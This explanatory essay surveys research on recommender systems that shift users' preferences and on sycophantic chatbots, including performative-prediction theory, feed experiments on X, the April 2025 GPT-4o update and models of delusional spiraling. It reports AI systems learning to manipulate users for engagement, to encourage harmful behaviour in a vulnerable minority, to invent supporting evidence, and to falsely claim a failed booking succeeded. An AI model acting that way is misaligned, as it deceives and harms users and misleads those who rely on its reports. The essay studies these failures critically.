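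Let *θ* be the model's parameters and *D*(*θ*) the distribution of data that people produce while that model is in use. The loss, *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*), is the model's error on a data point *z*. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it brings about:

*PR*(*θ*) = average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Changing *θ* changes both the predictions and the data, but ordinary retraining takes only the first effect into account. It fits the best new model to the data that people produced under the old one:

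*θ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = the *θ* that minimises the average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over *z* drawn from *D*(*θ<sub>t</sub>*)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

The sensitivity, *ε*, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The strong convexity, *γ*, is the minimum curvature of the loss. When it is high, errors rise steeply away from the best model. The smoothness, *β*, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*.

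### Minutes of chess

Suppose the site predicts how many minutes of chess Maya will watch tomorrow and recommends chess in proportion. She would watch 10 minutes anyway, plus *ε* minutes for each minute predicted:

*y* = 10 + *εθ*

If the loss is ½(*y* − *θ*)², both *γ* and *β* are 1, so retraining converges when *ε* is below 1. Each retraining sets *θ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = 10 + *εθ<sub>t</sub>*, the best fit to the latest data. With *ε* = 0.5, the predictions are 0, 10, 15, 17.5, and they converge to 20. With *ε* = 1.2, they are 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, and they keep growing until Maya has no time left.

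She might instead get tired of chess the more she sees of it, so that *y* = 22 − 1.2*θ*. A prediction of 10 would then be stable, but a site that starts by predicting 11 moves to 8.8, then 11.4, 8.3 and 12.1. Each retraining multiplies the error by −1.2, as each round did when the user and the software both overcorrected the cursor.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of their conditions does not hold, but it does not always fail. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some non-convex losses, using different assumptions about how the data respond. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers data that only partly respond to the model. If a share *α* of the data never responds, the condition relaxes to *ε* < *γ*/((1 − *α*)*β*). With *ε* = 1.2 and 30% of the data unaffected, each retraining multiplies the distance by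 0.84, so the predictions settle.

A more serious limitation for recommender systems is that the theory treats *D*(*θ*) as fixed, so the same model must produce the same data whenever a company uses it. But if Maya has learned to enjoy chess, she will respond to the feed from her first week differently than she did then.

### Stable, but for whose benefit?

At the stable point, Maya watches exactly the 20 minutes the site predicts, though she would have watched 10 without the recommendations. The data give the site no reason to change anything. They don't show whether she is glad about the extra 10 minutes, because the loss measures only accuracy.

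A stable model need not even be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe two groups of users. Suppose people in one group click on a political video with probability ½ + *μ* + *εθ* and people in the other with probability ½ − *μ* − *εθ*. The model predicts ½ + *θ* and ½ − *θ*. The stable value of *θ* is *μ*/(1 − *ε*), but the average squared error is lowest at *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*). With *μ* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.3, the figures for the first group are:

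| Model | *θ* | Predicted chance of a click | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Lowest error | 0.250 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The second model overstates the difference between the groups, but its error is lower because the exaggeration makes the groups differ more, and each person's clicks become easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and the most accurate models are close together when predictions have little influence. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that when the influence is stronger, with *ε* between *γ*/(2*β*) and *γ*/*β*, retraining can converge to the worst possible model. For example, let *θ* be how far a feed leans to one political side, from −1 to 1, and suppose users' tastes shift to *z* = 0.8*θ* in response. The site's loss is ½*θ*² − *zθ*, which falls when the feed matches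 users' tastes and rises when it offers less variety.

For any given tastes, the best lean is *θ* = *z*. Retraining therefore takes the feed from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, and eventually to 0. But once users' tastes have followed the feed, the loss is −0.3*θ*², which is highest at 0, so the site would do better with an extreme feed in either direction. The neutral feed is the worst outcome by the site's measure, though users may prefer it.

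*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey, distinguishes learning about a population from steering it. *Performative Power* (2022) explains that a firm with enough influence can reduce its loss by steering people to produce data it prefers. A system that plans ahead can find ways to do this, whereas plain retraining doesn't search for them because it takes the latest data as given.

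### What a longer horizon rewards

A myopic recommender chooses whatever is most likely to get the next click. One trained by reinforcement learning can aim for engagement over weeks or months, so it also benefits from anything that makes later clicks more likely. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because the site may have more content to match them or people who hold them may click more.

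Suppose Maya clicks on 5 varied videos a day. If the site showed her mostly celebrity gossip, she would click on only 3 a day for the first 20 days, but on 6 a day once she had acquired the taste. The site would lose 40 clicks and then gain 1 a day, so it would break even on day 60. A system that plans a month ahead would leave her tastes alone, while one that plans a year ahead would change them. The designers would not have to intend this, because training rewards whatever increases total clicks.

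To study this incentive, Carroll and colleagues simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. They represented each preference as a direction on a circle and started every user near 130°. At each step, a user chose from the items on offer, then shifted towards preferences that would make them engage more with the items they expected to see next. The researchers made users' choices more predictable in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could gain by moving users there.

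| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The last two columns show how much users would have valued the same items if their preferences had not changed, and if their preferences had changed as they would under a recommender that showed items at random. Carroll and colleagues use this random recommender as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

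The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one and concentrated users' preferences in one small region. What users consumed was worth almost nothing when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic system shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less.

The penalised system was trained to maximise the sum of all three scores, which partly explains its high values in the last two columns. Its engagement was 30% lower than that of the unpenalised long-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but it might matter to a company that earns money from engagement.

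Designers of a real system would have to estimate preferences from past clicks. When Carroll and colleagues did this in the simulation, they correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But they estimated the unpenalised system's combined score as 7.17 when it was 3.36, so they would have underestimated the harm. They also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, which may not be the case for every real recommender.

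Keeping the horizon short is only a partial solution. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove for a simple class of cases that, over a long enough horizon, influence always earns the system more reward if it leads to higher average reward. But clickbait earns reward even over a horizon of one click. Users lose trust in the recommendations only later, so a system must look further ahead to learn to avoid clickbait. They note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

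### Language models trained on users' approval

Chatbots can also learn from users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models in repeated rounds of conversation with simulated users, played by another language model, who gave thumbs up or thumbs down. Each round of training made the replies users liked more likely and those they disliked less likely. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and behaved almost entirely harmlessly at first.

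In one setting, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to give it within a few rounds. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so within a few rounds the model learned to claim that it had booked the ticket. In a third setting, it learned to play down the risks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, because those who went ahead gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues admit that this third setting is unrealistic. On political questions, the model became more sycophantic.

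In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to give them that encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone in this way would have lost the model more approval from the other 98% than it gained from the 2%. But the conversations contained clues about each user's character, so the model could learn a different behaviour for each group. Training on thousands of people's reactions therefore does not protect a minority if the model can tell who belongs to it.

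To reduce the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues mixed in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but this had little effect. It did improve the model's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. Using a language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

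These experiments provide more evidence about exploiting existing preferences than about changing them. Most of the simulated users already wanted what the model learned to give them, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten exchanges, it was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The experiments also included no real users. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small share of real people would reward such replies, which is plausible, but they did not measure that share.

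### Experiments on real feeds

Experiments with people have mostly tested how a feed affects its users, which is one half of the loop, and have focused on politics. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023.

Switching the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed increased their engagement and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from about 20% to 25%. Switching the algorithm off for people who had used the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported or how hostile they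 felt towards the other side (affective polarisation).

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the asymmetry. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those activists after switching it off. The chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of those who had not. What the chronological setting showed people therefore depended on what they had seen before, contrary to the assumption that *D*(*θ*) is fixed. However, participants had chosen their original setting, so the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

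This could explain why an earlier experiment, which replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 US election, found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Removing an algorithm cannot reveal an effect that persists after the algorithm is gone. But the experiment would also have found no effect if Meta's algorithms had never changed anyone's attitudes.

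Researchers can change how people feel about the other political party by reordering their social media feeds. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that moved hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in people's own feeds on X. The experiment lasted ten days and, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, included 1,256 US users. A press release reproduced in Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* compares the effect to at least three years of ordinary change. Because the researchers chose which posts to move, the experiment doesn't show what effect X's own algorithm has.

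*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of months of use.

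These experiments suggest that effects on political attitudes are often small or absent, and depend on the outcome and the length of exposure. None tests whether a recommender has learned to change users because doing so increases its reward. On X, posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so the algorithm may have promoted conservative posts simply because they were engaging. Testing for that incentive would require following users through several rounds of retraining and comparing recommenders that optimize over short and long horizons.

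### Which Bob should the system serve?

Even a company that could measure every change in its users' preferences would have to decide which preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues (2024) model this choice with a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind *s*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The function *R<sub>s</sub>*(*a*) is how good action *a* is according to a person in state *s*. The system's actions can change *s*, so the person may judge the same action differently before and after that change.

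In their example, Bob does not believe in conspiracy theories and does not want to see any. If the system shows him one, he becomes a believer and wants more. If it stops, he goes back to being a sceptic. Suppose the sceptical Bob values each conspiracy video at −100, the believing Bob values it at 100, and both value its absence at 0. Over ten days, a system could add up his rewards in several ways:

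real-time = sum of *R*<sub>*s<sub>t</sub>*</sub>(*a<sub>t</sub>*), using his state of mind on each day *t*

initial = sum of *R*<sub>*s*<sub>0</sub></sub>(*a<sub>t</sub>*), using his state of mind at the start

final = sum of *R*<sub>*s<sub>H</sub>*</sub>(*a<sub>t</sub>*), using his state of mind at the end

By the real-time measure, showing him a conspiracy video every day scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, while leaving him alone scores 0. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. With these numbers, each would lead the system to do the following:

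| Whose preferences count | If Bob starts as a sceptic | If Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: his own on each day | Conspiracies every day | Conspiracies every day |
| Final: those he ends up with | Conspiracies every day | Conspiracies every day |
| Initial: those he starts with | None | Conspiracies every day |
| Natural shifts: those he would have had each day without the system | None | One, then none |
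| Constrained real-time: his own, but they must change as they would without the system | None | None |
| Myopic: his current ones, looking only at today | None | Conspiracies every day |
| Privileged: one set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD: every version of Bob must do at least as well as without the system | None | None |

The final objective, which is to satisfy the preferences Bob ends up with, gives the system an incentive to make him easy to please. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual form of training on human feedback to this objective, because people judge a response after it may already have persuaded them.

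Serving Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts as a sceptic, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one. Asking him again later may not help, since he will say he wants to go on believing. Serving initial preferences does not even guarantee stability. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and to remain one even though he is unhappy.

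An idealised Bob could be a Bob without cognitive biases, or one who had thought carefully about the evidence. Designers who chose the right ideal could avoid the other failures in this example, but they would first have to decide what Bob ought to want. Carroll and colleagues point out that even the right ideal could cause trouble, for example if Derek's ideal self were a poet.

In this example, the objectives that compare Bob with what he would have been without the system look safest, partly because he recovers as soon as the videos stop. But people on X did not return to their earlier views when they switched off the algorithm. If Bob also stayed a believer after the videos stopped, the "natural" preferences of a Bob who starts as a believer would favour conspiracies every day.

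To avoid harm, ParetoUD permits a policy, including one that influences Bob, only if every possible version of him would accept the result. Among the permitted policies, it chooses one that can't be replaced by another without making some version of Bob worse off, unless the replacement is equally good for every version. When the versions disagree strongly, doing nothing may be the only option permitted.

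### When influence is legitimate

Many people use educational software or a therapy app because they want to change, so a rule against all influence would defeat the purpose. Carroll and colleagues show that the numbers alone are not enough to tell good influence from bad. Suppose a child values piano practice at −100 but would come to love it and value it at 100. Many people would approve of encouraging the child. But the mathematics is the same as in Bob's case, so an objective that protects Bob from conspiracies would also prevent a system from encouraging the child to practice.

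Approval after the fact is not enough to justify a change, because Bob, once he believes, also approves of what happened to him. Consent in advance is more persuasive. In another example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant refuses when she later asks for fast food, it follows her earlier request but overrides her present one. The case for refusing is strong if she is giving in to a craving she foresaw, but much weaker if her health has recovered and she has thought it over, so the assistant would need to know why she changed her mind.

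A more promising approach is to ask people how they are willing to be changed. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change in preferences itself, which their model cannot do directly. Bob could then accept being persuaded by evidence he can check but object to a feed that hides every rebuttal. This would also distinguish his situation from that of a child learning the piano, who has a teacher, can hear other music and may quit. It would not fully solve the problem, because influence can change these standards too. Once persuaded, Bob might come to see every rebuttal as propaganda and ask the system to hide it.

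Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count. But a friend who helps Bob doesn't usually profit when he watches more videos. A company that profits from his watching would have a commercial reason to choose the real-time objective, which rewards turning him into a believer.

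## Chatbots that agree: how a conversation can entrench a false belief

A recommender system influences what people believe by choosing what to show them. A chatbot can affect a belief more directly because it replies to what a person has just said. If a user mentions that they are starting to suspect a conspiracy and the chatbot agrees, they may state the idea more firmly in their next message, which gives the chatbot a firmer claim to agree with.

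Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or validate a user regardless of the truth. The Decoder describes someone who asked whether it had been all right to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

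Sycophancy is hard to measure because agreement is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model validates something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

### How training on human feedback produces sycophancy

Training on human feedback usually has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. They then adjust the chatbot to earn more reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of the second stage, in which

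new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × *e*<sup>*βr*</sup>

Here *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how strongly training favours answers with higher reward. Suppose a user says something false, and the original model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. If agreeing earns a reward of 1 and correcting earns 0, the share of agreeing answers rises to 40% when *β* is 1, 65% when *β* is 2 and 83% when *β* is 3.

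Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy increases exactly when agreement is positively correlated with the weight *e*<sup>*βr*</sup> among the original model's answers, where *r* is an answer's reward and *β* is the strength of training. If training is light, comparing average rewards is enough to predict the direction of the change. With heavier training, a few very highly rewarded answers can outweigh the rest. Suppose every correction earns 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, earns 4. Corrections earn more on average, so light training (*β* = 0.25) reduces agreement from 20% to 19%. At *β* = 1, however, agreement rises to 37%. A developer who checked only after light training would wrongly expect heavier training to reduce agreement too.

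They derive a remedy that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep sycophancy at its original level. In the first example, the penalty is 1. The model would still agree with the false claim 20% of the time, because the method is designed only to prevent an increase.

The theory shows how training amplifies a bias in the reward, but not how biased people's ratings are. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that preference data collected by the AI company Anthropic somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, other things being equal, and also favoured truthful answers.

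Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the same bias in three datasets. They calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare models), and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the bias depends heavily on who rates the answers and what they are asked.

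These figures make it unlikely that people always reward flattery. A weak bias can still matter, because training may amplify it, and a model that is often rewarded for agreeing when the user is right could learn to agree in general.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge, scoring rules that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that suppressed them. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

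### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. However, OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own product, and because several changes came at once, it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

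OpenAI had tried the new model on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Such a trial is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, since a model can pass by telling people what they want to hear. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. It has since said it will add such a test, and will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when users react well.

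OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### A rational user and an agreeable bot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model how a chatbot user can become dangerously confident in an outlandish belief over a long conversation, which they call "delusional spiraling". They simulate a user who reasons perfectly from what she knows, to test whether spiraling requires careless thinking.

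Suppose Dana can't decide whether the flu vaccine is dangerous, and gives each answer a probability of 50%. The vaccine is in fact safe. Each round of her conversation with a bot has four steps:

1. Dana states a view, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot obtains two pieces of evidence. Each one points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
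3. The bot reports one piece. With probability *π*, it acts sycophantically and reports whatever best supports the view Dana has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. Dana updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

At first, assume that Dana is naive and takes every report to be impartial. She would expect a report of danger with probability 3/5 if the vaccine were dangerous and 2/5 if it were safe, so each such report changes her odds that it is dangerous to

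new odds = old odds × (3/5) / (2/5) = old odds × 1.5

A report of safety divides the odds by 1.5. She starts at even odds, so 11 more reports of danger than of safety bring her to 86 to 1, or 98.9%. A twelfth brings her to 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

The bot isn't trying to convince her of anything, and would support the opposite view just as readily. The spiral arises because Dana tends to state the view she already leans towards. If *p* is her belief that the vaccine is dangerous, the next report will suggest danger with probability

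*πp* + (1 − *π*) × 2/5

This is more than one half when *p* is above 0.4 + 0.1/*π*. If the bot is sycophantic half the time, the tipping point is 60%, which Dana reaches after a single report of danger. Above that, her belief tends to drift further from the truth. If *π* is below 1/6, there is no tipping point, because truthful reports outweigh sycophantic ones whatever she believes. As a rough guide to real systems, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study that puts *π* between 50% and 70% for leading models.

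### Ten thousand conversations

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of *π*, from 0 to 1. They counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99% certain of the false answer at any point.

With an impartial bot, this happened very rarely, when the evidence was misleading by chance. The rate was already significantly higher at *π* = 0.1, and it rose to one half at *π* = 1. A bot that is always sycophantic gives Dana no information about the vaccine, so she is as likely to become certain that it is dangerous as that it is safe. If she first says that the vaccine is dangerous, the formulas above imply that she will become certain of it about 74% of the time.

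The researchers also simulated a bot that invented reports at random, regardless of what the user had said. This bot produced false certainty too, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every *π* above 0. Invented reports are therefore harmful even when they are random, and more harmful when they follow the user's opinions. Within the model, following the user's opinions causes the extra harm, because the two simulations differed only in how the bot chose its inventions.

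### True statements and warned users

One remedy is to stop the bot from inventing evidence, but it can still choose which true evidence to mention. When Dana says that the vaccine is dangerous, there is a 1 − (3/5)² = 64% chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports her, compared with 40% for a piece chosen at random. With a fully sycophantic bot of this kind, the tipping point rises from 50% to about 71%, so Dana needs more bad luck to reach it. In the simulations, false certainty became less common, but its rate still rose with *π* and was significantly higher than with the impartial bot even at *π* = 0.1.

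Another remedy is to warn the user. Once warned, Dana knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its reports, but not how often this bot chooses them that way. She starts by treating every value of *π* as equally likely, then learns about the bot and the vaccine together. She now reasons one level above the bot, as in the hierarchies used to train the kitchen agents.

Warned users became certain of something false much less often than naive ones. With a bot that could invent evidence, they did so significantly more often than with the impartial bot only when *π* was between 0.1 and 0.5. When the bot was more sycophantic than that, users could tell. But a user who recognises such a bot has no reliable source left, so her belief stays near 50% and she never learns that the vaccine is safe.

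The two remedies together did not eliminate the problem either, and warned users were misled more often by selected truths than by inventions. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection is harder to detect. The probabilities in their model show why:

| Bot | Supports Dana when she is wrong | Supports Dana when she is right |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 60% |
| Always sycophantic, true statements only | 64% | 84% |
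| Always sycophantic, can invent | 100% | 100% |

A bot that invents evidence never contradicts the user, which soon looks suspicious. A bot that only selects from real evidence will contradict her about a quarter of the time if she voices both views equally often, so it seems more independent than it is.

Even if she works out what the bot is doing, its statements are still true and count as evidence. Suppose she knows that it always selects facts in her favour. When she says the vaccine is dangerous and the bot supports her, the odds she gives to that claim should still rise by a factor of 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3. If she knew that it always invented support, the same reply would leave her odds unchanged.

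In this model, however, the danger to a warned user is small. She understands the bot accurately, so when she becomes 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most 1% of the time. Therefore, when the vaccine is safe, she will become 99% sure that it is dangerous in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over all values of *π*. For a naive user, the rate can be as high as one in two. Chandra and colleagues note that even a slight increase could affect many people, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million. Real warnings would also give people a much vaguer idea of how a chatbot chooses what to say than the model's warned user has.

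### What the model leaves out

Dana starts at 50%, but few people give an outlandish idea such a high probability. If she started at 1%, she would need 23 net reports of danger to reach 99%, instead of 12. She would also begin by stating the true view 99 times out of 100, and a sycophantic bot would support that view. The model therefore explains how a serious doubt can become certainty better than it explains where a strange belief comes from. Chandra and colleagues open with an accountant who started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe. He is very unlikely to have given that idea a 50% chance at the start.

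Dana also has no source of information except the bot. Suppose she has reached 99.2% with a bot that is sycophantic half the time, and a friend then gives her contrary evidence as strong as the bot's reports. Eleven pieces would bring her back to the tipping point, and a twelfth would bring her to 50%, where the bot's truthful reports would tend to lead her to the right answer. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) makes a similar point with a model that includes the user's own biases and love of flattery. A person in that model can settle into either of two beliefs, one of them delusional, and strong, authentic evidence can move them out of the delusional one. If this is right, isolation is especially dangerous, as when the accountant cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

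A more basic objection is that Dana isn't deluded in the clinical sense. The American psychiatric manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", whereas Dana changes her mind whenever the evidence changes. The model explains how someone can become certain of something false, but not why they stay certain after a friend shows them they're wrong. Chandra and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't cover other common symptoms, such as spending excessive time with the chatbot and withdrawing from other people.

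### Experiments on flattering advice

The clearest causal evidence from people concerns a milder kind of belief, that they were in the right in an argument. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed users' actions. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

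The researchers then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Participants received either replies that endorsed their side of a conflict or replies that disapproved of it. In two experiments they read a single reply about a conflict they had to imagine themselves in, and in the third they discussed one from their own past in an eight-turn chat. The table gives the difference that endorsement made, on a seven-point scale:

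| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People were randomly assigned to the replies they received, so the replies caused these differences. The flattery's share of the effect is less clear, because the experiments had no neutral condition. Criticism may have caused part of the difference by making people in the other group less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues say that a neutral condition is hard to construct because people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

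Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

People trusted a reply less when it was labeled as coming from an AI system than when they believed a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. This did not test the warning in Chandra and colleagues' model, because the label did not mention flattery.

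People preferred the replies that misled them. They rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. These preferences could lead a developer to train a more sycophantic model, and they help explain why the trial of the GPT-4o update looked encouraging. But each participant had only one session, with a model whose behaviour the researchers had fixed in advance. The experiments therefore show how agreement affects people and that people reward it, but they did not test what happens when a model adapts to those rewards and people then respond to the changed model.

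### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed much longer interactions, with 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some participants answered a survey that asked for such cases, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them. The researchers left out logs with no signs of delusion. The sample therefore can't show how common delusional spirals are, or how these conversations differ from harmless ones.

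A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the human majority in 77.9% of the cases the researchers checked. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages, though Moore and colleagues give the sycophantic share as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Both figures are hard to interpret because the study counts summarising what the user has said as sycophancy. Such summaries appear in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages and are common in ordinary helpful conversations. The study had no comparison group to show how much of the remaining sycophancy was unusual.

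The logs contain several things that Dana's conversation does not. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance. All 19 participants expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot, and 18 received messages in which it claimed to have feelings or implied that it was sentient. The chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against a user's belief. Chandra and colleagues' model does not cover people who continue because they feel admired or loved, since its bot affects the user only through the evidence it reports.

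Conversations went on more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, but people who are already deeply involved may also be more likely both to express romantic feelings and to keep going. Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations, which can't separate these explanations.

It can't settle the role of prior illness either, because the researchers had no official diagnoses. Someone who is becoming ill may turn to a chatbot and write to it for hours, in which case the long conversations would be partly a symptom. People have long built delusions around new technology. A well-known 1919 paper described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. According to Chandra and colleagues, the accountant had no history of mental illness, but one press account cannot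 rule out an undiagnosed condition. Illness and sycophancy could also act together, because a person who keeps returning to the same fear gives an agreeable chatbot more opportunities to confirm it.

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a commentary by Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), concludes that nobody has established a direct causal link between chatbots and the most severe outcomes, such as suicide. It also discusses a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, in which those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the trial did not randomise time spent, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more.

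Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions, so better evidence will probably have to come from following users over time. The GPT-4o update might offer a limited natural experiment, since it made the model more sycophantic for several days before OpenAI reversed it. OpenAI could compare users' messages from before, during and after those days, though the period might be too short to reveal a spiral.

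### Are current models less sycophantic?

Sycophantic replies fell by more than half from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in OpenAI's launch test. This is the best sign of improvement, although OpenAI was testing its own product. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 still produced sycophantic and delusional messages in their participants' logs, but most of the chats were with GPT-4o, and there were too few with GPT-5 to say which model was worse.

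Results from different studies can't be combined to show a trend. Cheng and colleagues counted every endorsement of a user's actions, deserved or not, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, so a lower figure in the second study would not mean that models had improved. Measuring progress would require asking successive versions of a model the same questions.

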